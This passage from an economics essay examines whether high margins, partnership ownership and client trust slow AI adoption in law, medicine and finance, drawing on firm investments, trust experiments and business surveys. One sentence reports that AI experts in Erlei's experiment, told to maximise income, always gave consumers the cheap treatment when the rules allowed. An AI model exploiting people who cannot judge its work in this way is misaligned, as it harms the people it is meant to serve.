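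A firm can even use a departed partner's money for a long project. The ABA Journal's *Capital-contribution disputes increase as partners pay more than ever* describes a dispute from the mid-2010s in which a former partner of the firm Otterbourg alleged that it would not return his $382,880 for another 13 years, when its lease ended. The firm replied that its owners had agreed to spend the money on its office and technology. Keeping a departed partner's capital helps the firm's finances but makes the horizon problem worse, because the partner waits for the money and still gets no share of the returns.

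### Rules against outside owners

Outside investors could solve the problem, since they do not retire from the firm and can resell their stakes, but most US states do not allow lawyers to take them on. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to share fees with nonlawyers or to form partnerships with them to practise law. It also bars lawyers from practising in a firm that nonlawyers own even in part, as Law Commentary notes of Arizona's former version of the rule. Supporters of the rule fear that investors would press lawyers to put profit ahead of their clients.

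Many states have a similar rule for doctors, known as the ban on the corporate practice of medicine. In its strict form, it bars companies owned by nondoctors from employing doctors to treat patients. States define and enforce the ban differently, and many exempt hospitals.

Large banks face no such restriction. Goldman Sachs was a partnership until it sold shares to the public in 1999, and its owners can now sell their claim on future profits on any trading day. The horizon problem cannot explain slow adoption at a listed bank or a large hospital. It applies mainly to law firms, doctor-owned practices and smaller advisory firms, a much narrower group than "finance, law and medicine".

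### Ways round the rules

Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4, effective January 2021. It now licenses "alternative business structures", which the Arizona Supreme Court (2025) defines as businesses that provide legal services and include nonlawyers with an economic interest or decision-making authority. The state has approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026). Washington State's supreme court has approved a pilot scheme, while California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted how their lawyers can associate with such firms from other states.

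Arizona has also become stricter. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reports that licensed firms must now provide legal services themselves, not just refer clients to other lawyers, and must devote at least part of their business to people in Arizona. Later that year, in *Alternative Business Structure Application of DMX Partners, LLC* (2026), the state's supreme court found that the company did not meet the requirements for a licence, partly because its connection to the state was too weak. The committee that reviews applications had recommended approval by a divided vote. An investor hoping to use an Arizona licence to build a national law firm therefore faces resistance both inside and outside the state.

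England and Wales allowed nonlawyers to own law firms earlier, under the Legal Services Act 2007. Such firms need a special licence, and regulators issued the first ones in 2011. Gateley, a commercial law firm, sold shares on the London stock market in 2015, but the largest London firms have remained partnerships. Some have American offices and must also follow American rules, but their choice still suggests that many partners would reject outside investors even if the law allowed them.

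American law firms that want outside money without leaving their home state can set up a management services organisation. The lawyers still own the firm, and an investor buys a stake in a separate company that charges the firm for services such as technology, offices and support staff. In October 2026 Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a Los Angeles firm that defends insurance cases, used this arrangement to take money from the private equity firm Charlesbank. Lewallen (2026), in *Kirkland and Weil advise as US insurance firm takes PE investment*, cites a Financial Times report that put the deal at $700 million. The law firm will use the money to expand into new markets and invest in AI and data science.

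Private equity firms have long used the same arrangement in medicine. A doctor owns the practice, and the investors' company runs nearly everything except the treatment. Some states now regard this as evasion, and Oregon passed a law in 2025 that limits such companies' control.

A private equity fund usually wants to sell within several years, but it can sell to a buyer who will pay for later profits, which a retiring partner cannot do. Whether AI adoption speeds up depends on how much of the fund's money stays in the business, since partners may prefer to keep it for themselves.

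### Rented AI and the cost of changing the work

Much of this applies only if AI requires capital, and a firm can rent most AI tools by subscription and cancel them later. Suppose the partnership's $60 million in revenue comes from eighty lawyers, including the partners, each billing 1,500 hours a year at an average of $500 an hour. At $200 a month for each lawyer, licences would cost $192,000 a year, or less than $10,000 a partner. If the tool raised profit by $15,000 a partner in the same year, even a partner retiring that December would vote for it.

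The objection is right that a lack of capital doesn't stop partnerships from buying AI, but it may still stop them from changing how they work. If each of the eighty lawyers spent 40 hours learning new methods instead of billing clients, the firm would lose $1.6 million in fees, more than eight times the cost of the licences. It might also need lawyers to write down how they do each task, test the AI on old cases and decide who must approve its work. The partners would bear these costs first and get the benefits over many years, as in the horizon problem.

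Lawyers have to check the output for as long as they use the tool, which reduces each year's saving. If checking took as much time as the tool saved, nobody should want the tool, whatever their retirement date. Unlike an upfront expense, checking does not make a retiring partner pay now for benefits that only later partners will receive.

A&O Shearman, a London-based firm with large American offices, is the clearest evidence of how these costs compare. In November 2026 it committed $1.1 billion to AI over five years. *A&O Shearman Announces €1bn AI Investment* (Chronicle.lu, 2026) reports that most of this will be lawyers' time, not cash. *A&O Shearman lawyers ordered to sacrifice billable hours to build AI tools* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that each practice must spend at least 3% of its billable hours building AI tools for its own area of law. At the hypothetical partnership, 3% of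 billable hours would be worth $1.8 million a year, over nine times the price of its licences.

The plan averages $220 million a year. A&O Shearman (2026) reported revenue of $3.7 billion and pre-tax profit of $1.6 billion for its latest financial year, so the plan equals about 6% of revenue or 14% of profit. It probably costs the firm less than that, because some of the lawyers would not have billed all of those hours. The firm also sells AI services to clients and other law firms, so it may earn some of the money back sooner than a firm that only used the tools itself.

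A&O Shearman's plan supports the view that serious use of AI takes far more than a subscription, since the firm was already using AI widely when it made the commitment, with 96% of its partners using its AI tools in September 2026. But the plan also shows that the horizon problem does not always prevent investment, because the partners agreed to give up that much time for five years even though some of them will presumably leave before the benefits arrive.

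### Kirkland & Ellis's $500 million

Kirkland & Ellis is even stronger evidence against the claim that partnerships will not invest, because its plan involves more cash. The firm confirms on its website that it plans to spend $500 million on its own AI platform (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Its chair, Jon Ballis, told the Financial Times that it would spend around $100 million this year and "hundreds of millions more" over the next four years, as The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform* reports. The equity partners are paying for it themselves, according to Borman's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race Just Escalated*.

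About 66% of Kirkland's 1,700 partners have no equity, or ownership share, in the firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Baker Botts Partner Pay Shift Drives Record Hiring Spree*. If the remaining 580 or so shared the cost equally, each would give up about $170,000 this year and $860,000 over the whole programme.

These sums are small for a firm of Kirkland's size. Legal Cheek's *Kirkland & Ellis sets aside $500 million to build its own AI* reports that the firm's revenue recently reached $10.6 billion, so this year's spending is only about 1% of revenue. High profits made the programme easier to afford, which is the opposite of what the success argument implies. A firm that holds little capital can still invest heavily if it earns enough each year and its partners agree to withdraw less.

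Kirkland also seems to be paying mostly for the work that surrounds AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) reports that the firm can swap the underlying models without rebuilding its platform. More than 250 of its lawyers, including about 100 equity partners, are helping to build the system, alongside more than 180 engineers and data scientists. The firm has advertised for someone to manage its own AI computing hardware but would not say whether it had bought any.

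The programme is only partial evidence against the horizon problem, because the partners may expect quick benefits, such as winning clients from rivals, that could reward even those close to retirement. Kirkland gave Bloomberg Law no target for its return on the money and would not say what would make it reconsider if rivals could soon buy equally good AI off the shelf.

Smaller partnerships cannot easily copy Kirkland. If the twenty-partner firm also spent 1% of its revenue, it would have $600,000 a year, enough for its licences and perhaps two engineers. Its own lawyers would have to supply most of the time for redesigning its work, and its partners would have to vote to give up the fees.

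## Client trust as a brake and as an advantage

Partners considering whether to redesign their work also have to guess how clients will react. According to the success argument, client trust slows adoption. But trust could also make change easier, since a client who trusts a firm may let it choose its own tools.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

A customer can judge a coat before buying it and a bottle of wine after drinking it. A client whose lawyer recommends settling a lawsuit for $2 million may never find out whether a trial would have gone better. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for such services.

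Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) write in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the defining feature of credence goods is that buyers do not know what quality of service they need. Afterwards they can see whether the problem has gone away, but not whether something cheaper would also have worked. A dishonest expert can therefore sell too little treatment or too much, or charge for an expensive treatment and provide a cheap one. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

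Since clients cannot judge the work, they look for other reasons to expect good service. A firm with a reputation has future business to lose if it cheats. A personal tie gives the client some knowledge of the adviser's character, and a licence shows that the adviser has minimum training and can lose the right to practise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add professional oaths and warranties, which discourage experts from doing too little.

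Clients cannot learn from any of these whether a firm uses the best available technology. A law firm whose AI finds better arguments may struggle to prove it, so the improvement may win few new clients. Clients can see a lower fee, however, so a firm gains a more visible advantage from AI if it passes on its savings.

### The "money doctors" model

Professional fund managers do worse on average, after fees, than funds that track the market, yet many people still hire them. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) explains this by comparing financial advisers to doctors. Many investors are too anxious to buy shares on their own and would leave their money in the bank if they had no manager they trusted. A trusted manager makes the risk feel smaller, and investors will pay for that. In the model, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising, and does not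 depend on past results.

An investor in the model puts a share *x* of their wealth into risky assets, which they expect to return *R* more than a safe account. The manager charges a fee *f*, the variance of the return is *σ*, and *a* measures the investor's anxiety. The investor's benefit is:

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ

The best choice of *x* is (R − f)/(aσ), which gives a benefit of (R − f)²/(2aσ). With a less trusted manager, anxiety rises from *a* to *a/τ*, where *τ* lies between 0 and 1, so the benefit is multiplied by *τ*. The investor therefore stays with the trusted manager as long as:

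R − trusted manager's fee ≥ √τ × (R − rival's fee)

Suppose shares return 6% more than a bank account, a rival charges 0.5%, and *τ* is 0.81. The trusted manager can charge up to 6 − 0.9 × 5.5 = 1.05%, over twice as much for the same shares. If the rival then uses AI to cut its fee to 0.2%, the most the trusted manager can charge falls to 0.78%. For a more loyal client, with a *τ* of 0.25, the maximum falls only from 3.25% to 3.1%. Trust therefore lets a firm earn a higher margin, but it fully protects the firm from a cheaper rival only if its clients would not consider anyone else.

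In the model, trust is permanent. If investors became as comfortable with an automated adviser as with their current manager, *τ* would rise to 1 and the manager could charge no more than the automated adviser.

### How trust can slow adoption

Trust slows adoption most directly by keeping clients from switching, even to a rival that has used AI to cut its costs. Entrants with better tools therefore grow slowly, which can delay adoption across a whole sector. Gennaioli and colleagues likewise conclude that trust makes investors less likely to move to managers with better results.

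Firms may also fear that one visible AI error will ruin their reputation. Suppose a client brings a firm $300,000 in profit a year and would normally stay for ten years. AI would save the firm $15,000 a year on that client's work, but if it made a serious error in the first year, the client would leave and the firm would lose $3 million in profit. On these figures, using AI that year is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the risk of such an error.

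*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that clients penalise even harmless mistakes. In the experiment, 166 people imagined being a patient and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. In some versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them with the help of AI or a reference book. The scan always succeeded, but the mistakes still lowered participants' ratings of the technician. The AI never made a mistake, so the study cannot show whom patients would blame for an AI error.

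The same experiment gives firms a reason to use AI as a checker. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on a seven-point scale when AI monitored the whole scan, and at 4.61 when the technician worked without AI. When the technician had to ask the AI for help, the rating was 4.99, not significantly different from the rating without AI. Kim and colleagues found no such benefit from monitoring in an earlier study of academic advice, so the benefit may apply only where mistakes are dangerous.

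Clients also pay for a named professional to sign the work. The signer accepts responsibility for it, and can lose a licence or be sued for negligence. A careful professional must therefore check the work before signing it. If a legal opinion takes seven hours to research and draft and three to check, AI that cuts research and drafting to one hour reduces the total from ten hours to four. If no signature were needed, the total could fall to one hour.

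*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how much liability matters in a market game played for real money. Each consumer had either a large or a small problem, without knowing which, and could go to one of four competing experts or leave with a small sum. When experts were free to cheat, 66% of consumers went to an expert if the experts were human, but only 44% to 50% did if they were AI. When the rules required experts to solve the problem, about 78% went to one, whether the experts were human or AI.

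Consumers had good reason to distrust the AI, because Erlei had told it to maximise the expert's income and it always chose the cheap treatment when the rules allowed. The AI experts also set their own prices, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that many clients want protection more than a human expert, so an entrant that accepted liability for its AI's work might win them over. Real liability may reassure them less than Erlei's rule did, because a lawyer who loses a case is liable only if negligent.

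### How trust can speed adoption

A trusted firm can often adopt AI without clients seeing it, using it for research and first drafts while the client deals with the same person as before. One patient quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools did not interest him. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. In the focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, people who had known their doctor for a long time tended to say that AI would not change their view of the doctor. Both studies were small, and the participants were describing what they thought they would do.

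Clients may also accept AI more readily when someone they trust recommends it. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 American adults to choose between a human specialist and a clinic where AI would make the diagnosis. About 47% chose the AI clinic. The odds of choosing it rose by 25% when the family doctor in the story presented it as the usual choice, and by 48% when the doctor said that studies had shown the AI to be more accurate than specialists. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing AI, that chance would rise to about 56% in the first case and 60% in the second. A promise by the doctor to explain the results made no significant difference.

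Many large companies employ their own lawyers, who can judge an outside firm's work, so legal advice is less of a credence good for these companies. They can keep the partners they trust and insist that those partners use AI, as some banks now do. A family going through a divorce usually lacks both the knowledge and the bargaining power to demand this.

### Experiments on AI advice

Many recent medical experiments test attitudes to a doctor who uses AI, since few patients receive a diagnosis from AI alone. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which AI analysed a rash, and asked them to choose one visit from each pair. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 11.1 points more likely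 if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the AI. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI that was equally good raised the chance by 19.1 points, and AI that was better than a specialist raised it by 32.5.

Adding these averages gives a rough idea of how much accuracy people would give up to see a clinician. An AI as good as a general practitioner scores 37.5 points with a clinician present, while an AI better than a specialist scores 32.5 without one. On average, people might therefore slightly prefer seeing a clinician even if the diagnosis were less accurate. However, the study estimated the effect of each feature separately and did not test this comparison.

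Patients can trust advice less and still intend to follow it. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, showed 1,185 American adults recommendations from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. The odds of trusting the recommendation were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator, but the odds of intending to follow it were only 16% lower. Participants were about as likely to intend to follow a recommendation from a doctor using AI as one from a doctor alone.

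*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two German experiments with 489 and 570 people. In the first, trust averaged 5.00 out of 7 when AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features of an eye scan. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly. In the second, the gap in trust disappeared when the doctor examined the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion. A clinic can easily adopt that order, but doing so saves the doctor little time.

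People are sometimes more willing to act on legal advice from AI than from lawyers when they don't know the source. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports this result in two experiments, with 100 and 78 people. In a third, 110 people could tell the two sources apart better than chance but made many mistakes. The answers differed in length and complexity, so people may have been responding to the AI's style.

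In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people rated the same financial facts and recommendations, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. They rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, a small to moderate difference. The planner's style still scored higher on eight measures when the advice had no label. An AI company could therefore close part of this gap by changing how its product writes.

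### What happens when firms disclose AI use

Professionals often lose some trust when they tell people they use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it said the doctor used AI for administration, and 3.15 when it said the doctor used AI to decide on treatment. The effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the differences between the kinds of AI use were not statistically significant.

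Another American experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, also found that mentioning AI reduced trust in a doctor and willingness to seek help. Republicans did not respond significantly differently to moderate and extensive use of AI, although the researchers had predicted they would. If this holds more widely, a firm loses most of the trust when it first admits to using AI and loses little more by using it heavily. Disclosure would then discourage firms from adopting AI without limiting how much they use it once they have.

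The penalty extends beyond medicine. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, in which trust fell every time someone disclosed using AI. Summarising the experiments, *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that trust fell because AI use made people's work seem less legitimate, and that it fell less among those who already viewed AI favourably. The penalty may therefore shrink if attitudes to AI improve.

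Keeping quiet about AI also carries a risk. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of real crisis counselling conversations, found that some clients suspected their counsellor of using AI. Counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client had much better outcomes than those who avoided the subject, although more skilled counsellors may have been more likely to respond well. People can also suspect AI where there is none, so avoiding AI does not entirely protect a firm from suspicion.

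Disclosure can help if it addresses the client's worry. In another part of Erlei's experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to AI and choose its goal. When consumers could see the goal, experts whose AI aimed for the greatest total benefit to both sides attracted more consumers than experts who made their own decisions. This advantage disappeared when the goal was hidden. Real clients would find it much harder to verify what goal a firm had given its AI.

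In most of the medical experiments, participants did not know the doctor. Reis and colleagues used advertisements for fictitious doctors, and Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in unfamiliar clinics or at times when the regular doctor was away. The results therefore apply more to winning new clients than to keeping existing ones. Entrants have no existing clients, so disclosure may hurt them more than it hurts established firms.

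### What people say and what they do

Clients look more resistant to AI in opinion surveys than in experiments. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults, 63% said they would most trust a diagnosis that a doctor made alone, while 27% preferred a doctor who then consulted AI. In *The State of Client Trust in AI-Enabled Legal Services*, Carvill, who works for a polling company that sells research to businesses, reports that 56% of British consumers said it would affect their trust if a law firm used AI without telling them. Survey respondents give up nothing by objecting to AI, whereas a real client might have to accept a higher fee or a longer wait.

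Some people already act on AI advice with little checking. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users handled AI advice on real legal problems. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to check the advice. Others acted on it because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them. Many people with legal problems cannot get a lawyer at all, so this behaviour does not show that law firms are losing clients.

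Patients who use AI to diagnose themselves mostly still defer to doctors, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Those whose AI diagnosis matched their doctor's tended to report more trust in the doctor. In such cases, AI may make clients more loyal to a professional, even one who does not use it.

Earlier research often found that people prefer human judgment even when an algorithm performs better, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Robertson and colleagues describe experiments in which patients were less willing to book a diagnosis by a robot than by a human, and would pay significantly more for the human. In their own interviews with 24 patients, most chose a cancer specialist over an AI laboratory even after hearing that the laboratory was more accurate.

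The results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. People still often penalise professionals for using AI, but their intentions change less than their trust, and in the study by Kim and colleagues, constant checking by AI improved the technician's ratings. Part of the difference arises because the older studies often set a human against a machine, while the newer ones usually combine them. Some of the newer papers also use answers collected before people had seen today's much more capable systems. Rossi and colleagues surveyed people in mid-2024, and Bracic and colleagues finished their survey in January 2025.

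Erlei's participants had their own money at stake, but none of these experiments followed a real firm's clients to see whether they left after the firm adopted AI. The partners of a law firm therefore have little direct evidence about how their clients would behave. If the partners overestimate the risk of losing clients, they may delay adoption even though most clients would have stayed.

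## What firm surveys show about who adopts AI

In surveys of American firms, finance and professional services use more AI than other sectors. We would expect the opposite if high margins, capital-light ownership and loyal clients slowed adoption. But most firms that use AI use it for only a few things, so these surveys are better evidence of whether profitable firms adopt AI than of how far it changes their work.

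### How the Census Bureau asks about AI

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed those words to "in any of its business functions".

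The share answering yes jumped from about 10% in October to about 17% in November. Few firms could have adopted AI in those weeks, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's reasons for the change. Some respondents had answered no because they didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, and others had done so even though they used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards and publishes a rival estimate, supports the new question. A Census economist told Ramp that the change was a mistake because it meant starting the series again.

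The change in survey wording also affects comparisons between sectors. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that the new wording raised measured AI use by 10.6 percentage points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. This implies that professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Comparisons made before November 2025 would therefore have exaggerated the relative lead of professional firms.

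The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new term, the share of health care businesses reporting AI use fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, while the share of all businesses fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording may not have caused the fall in health care, since that sector's figure had also dropped three points between earlier surveys.

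Short-term movements in these figures can mislead in other ways. In September 2025, a widely shared chart seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, a period when the survey wording did not change.

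### Why other sources give higher rates

Reputable surveys put American AI adoption at the end of 2025 anywhere from 18% to 78%. Allen explains that they measure different things. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that 78% of workers had an employer that used it.

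The last figure gives large firms more weight. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and one has 910. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. Allen thinks differences of this kind probably explain most of the gap between the surveys. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census Bureau's own study, also weighted its answers by employment, and its figure rose only from 18% to 32%. Weighting by employment cannot explain the remaining 46-point gap between the Census figure and the executives' figure.

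Allen suggests several other causes. Executives may know more about what their firms do, but they may also feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient. Census respondents may still assume that the bureau wants to hear only about substantial use. The results also depend on which businesses reply. About 117,000 answered the bureau's special questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, only around 10% of those asked.

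Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on what businesses report about themselves. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays an AI company through Ramp's cards or bill-payment service. By this measure, adoption was 46.6% in December 2025, and more than half of Ramp's customers were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers may be keener on new technology than most businesses, but the index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It does not measure how much businesses use the AI they pay for.

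British figures vary just as widely. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. Surveys of executives in Britain and three other countries, taken a few months earlier, give an average of 69%.

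For the success argument, the exact rate matters less than which firms are ahead, and the surveys agree much better about that.

### Which sectors and firms are ahead

In early May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, as did 33.9% in finance and insurance. About 20% of all businesses and 14% of those in retail used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate in professional services was about 33% at the end of 2025. A separate survey of workers in November 2025 found a similar pattern, with 63% of those in finance and 62% in professional services saying they used generative AI at work. Finance and insurance are also close behind the information sector in Ramp's data.

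In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.3% of health care businesses used AI, close to the 25.0% of all businesses. Health care ranks below retail in Ramp's data, perhaps because many clinics get AI as part of other software. The Census category for health care also includes child care. Doctors' offices and other outpatient services use AI at about twice the rate of nursing homes.

These categories are broad. Professional services, for example, include lawyers and accountants but also advertising agencies, engineers and firms that write software for others, so a high adoption rate for the whole group does not show that law firms are ahead.

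Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages for the six surveys to early October 2026, the share of firms using AI falls from 40.7% among those with at least 250 employees to 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. Below that size the rate hardly varies, though it is slightly higher among firms with one to four employees (23.3%) than among those with five to nineteen. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services use AI.

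For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia with the help of the countries' central banks. They found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI, which fits poorly with the view that successful firms adopt last. But younger firms also used AI more than older ones, which that view predicts because young firms have less existing business to protect. Productivity is also an imperfect measure of success, because the survey defines it as sales per employee, which can be high because of either efficiency or high prices.

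The sector figures rule out the simplest version of the argument, that highly profitable industries use AI less than others, but high profits could still delay adoption. Banks and consultancies work mostly with text and numbers, which AI handles well, while restaurants have fewer uses for it. Banks should therefore be well ahead of restaurants even if their profits slow them down. To test whether success delays adoption, we would need to know how much AI the same banks would use if their margins were thinner, which sector averages can't show.

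### What firms do with AI

Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census study asked about. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers at these firms mostly used generative AI to write and edit, search for information and analyse documents. Two-thirds of users said AI helped people with their tasks without replacing any. Where AI had replaced tasks, 71% of firms said it had replaced only a small number.

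Only about 2% of firms said AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, and slightly more said it had increased it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. However, the Census study found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing their operations. After controlling for those two factors, it found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. Forecasters trying to predict when AI will affect employment should therefore pay more attention to how firms reorganise than to how many use AI.

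Executives also report small effects. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity. Over two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives and found somewhat larger effects. More than half of their firms had invested in AI. The researchers used the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI to calculate its effect on output per worker in 2025. They found that it had raised output per worker by about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing,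 construction and low-skill services. If that is right, the sectors that should be slowest to adopt AI under the success argument have gained the most so far. Spending is still small, with median planned spending on AI in 2026 at $35,000, less than a tenth of 1% of the median revenue of $46 million.

Baslandze and colleagues also asked firms that had not invested in AI why they hadn't. The most common reason was that the technology was too immature (42%), and 36% said their workers were not trained to use it. Others were worried about privacy. None of these reasons is about comfortable profits, but an executive is unlikely to say in a survey that the firm is too profitable to make the effort. Calling the technology too immature could also reflect a sensible decision to wait for a better tool.

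According to The Next Web, 41% of British businesses told the Office for National Statistics that nothing was stopping them from adopting AI, and many of these firms already use it in a shallow way. A firm that sees no obstacle but still does little with AI may have enough slack to delay, or it may have found that AI is of little use to it.

### Depth of use in the largest companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how deeply companies use AI. They used annual reports to separate real use from hype, because American law forbids listed companies to make materially false statements in them. They collected every paragraph that mentioned AI and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5 for each year from 2016 to 2025. A score of 1 meant the company showed no sign of using AI, 3 meant AI was part of particular products or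 processes, and 5 meant AI was central to its strategy and spread throughout its operations.

In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which meant that they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. Two-thirds of these companies were in technology. The results for some industries, as rounded percentages of companies, were:

| Industry | No use mentioned (1) | Exploring (2) | Pilot (3) | In production (4) | Deeply integrated (5) |
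|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0 | 0 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| Commercial and professional services | 7 | 14 | 43 | 21 | 14 |
| Health care equipment and services | 6 | 11 | 51 | 26 | 6 |
| Diversified financial firms | 2 | 7 | 61 | 22 | 7 |
| Insurance | 4 | 26 | 61 | 9 | 0 |
| Banks | 8 | 0 | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Retailing | 24 | 12 | 53 | 6 | 6 |
| Utilities | 48 | 13 | 35 | 3 | 0 |

Nearly all banks use AI, but none has integrated it deeply. This fits the success argument if the argument is about how deeply firms adopt AI. The other financial firms fit it less well, since 29% of diversified financial firms scored 4 or 5, compared with 12% of retailers.

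The scores also depend on what companies choose to write. The researchers call a score of 3 a pilot, but a company that uses AI widely can also score 3 if it says little about the financial results. Fiserv, a payments company, scored 3 for 2024 although it reported using AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention in several products. Some banks may therefore use AI more deeply than their scores suggest. The study leaves out law partnerships and doctor-owned practices, so it cannot test whether capital-light ownership slows adoption.

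### Why the correlations don't settle the question

Two of these studies connect AI use to how well firms are doing. The Census study found that firms with broader AI use reported better commercial performance. However, firms described their performance only in general terms, so the finding does not show a link between AI and profit margins.

Yu and colleagues compared each company's margin (net income divided by revenue) with its own margin in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. Outside technology, margins were about 2.7 percentage points lower when companies were at the pilot stage than when they reported no use of AI, and 12.6 points higher when they had reached deep integration. Only 19 of these companies had reached deep integration, so a few of them could account for much of the second figure.

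Yu and colleagues think margins fall at first because companies pay for data systems and reorganisation before they see the benefits. This would resemble the switchover disruption that may make profitable firms hesitate. Alternatively, companies whose margins have already fallen may try AI because they need to cut costs, which would fit the success argument. Neither explanation has strong support, because the lower margins at the pilot stage were no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared companies only with others in the same sector and year.

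The link between deep integration and high margins is just as hard to interpret. Profitable firms can afford to experiment with AI, as Kirkland & Ellis did, but AI may also raise profit. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which used Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, found causal evidence that AI lowered their productivity and profitability in the short run, with gains coming later. A survey taken soon after adoption could therefore understate how well AI users eventually do. Yu and colleagues also compared each year's margins with the previous year's AI score, so that the profits could not have caused the adoption. But they point out that a firm may adopt AI because it expects a good year.

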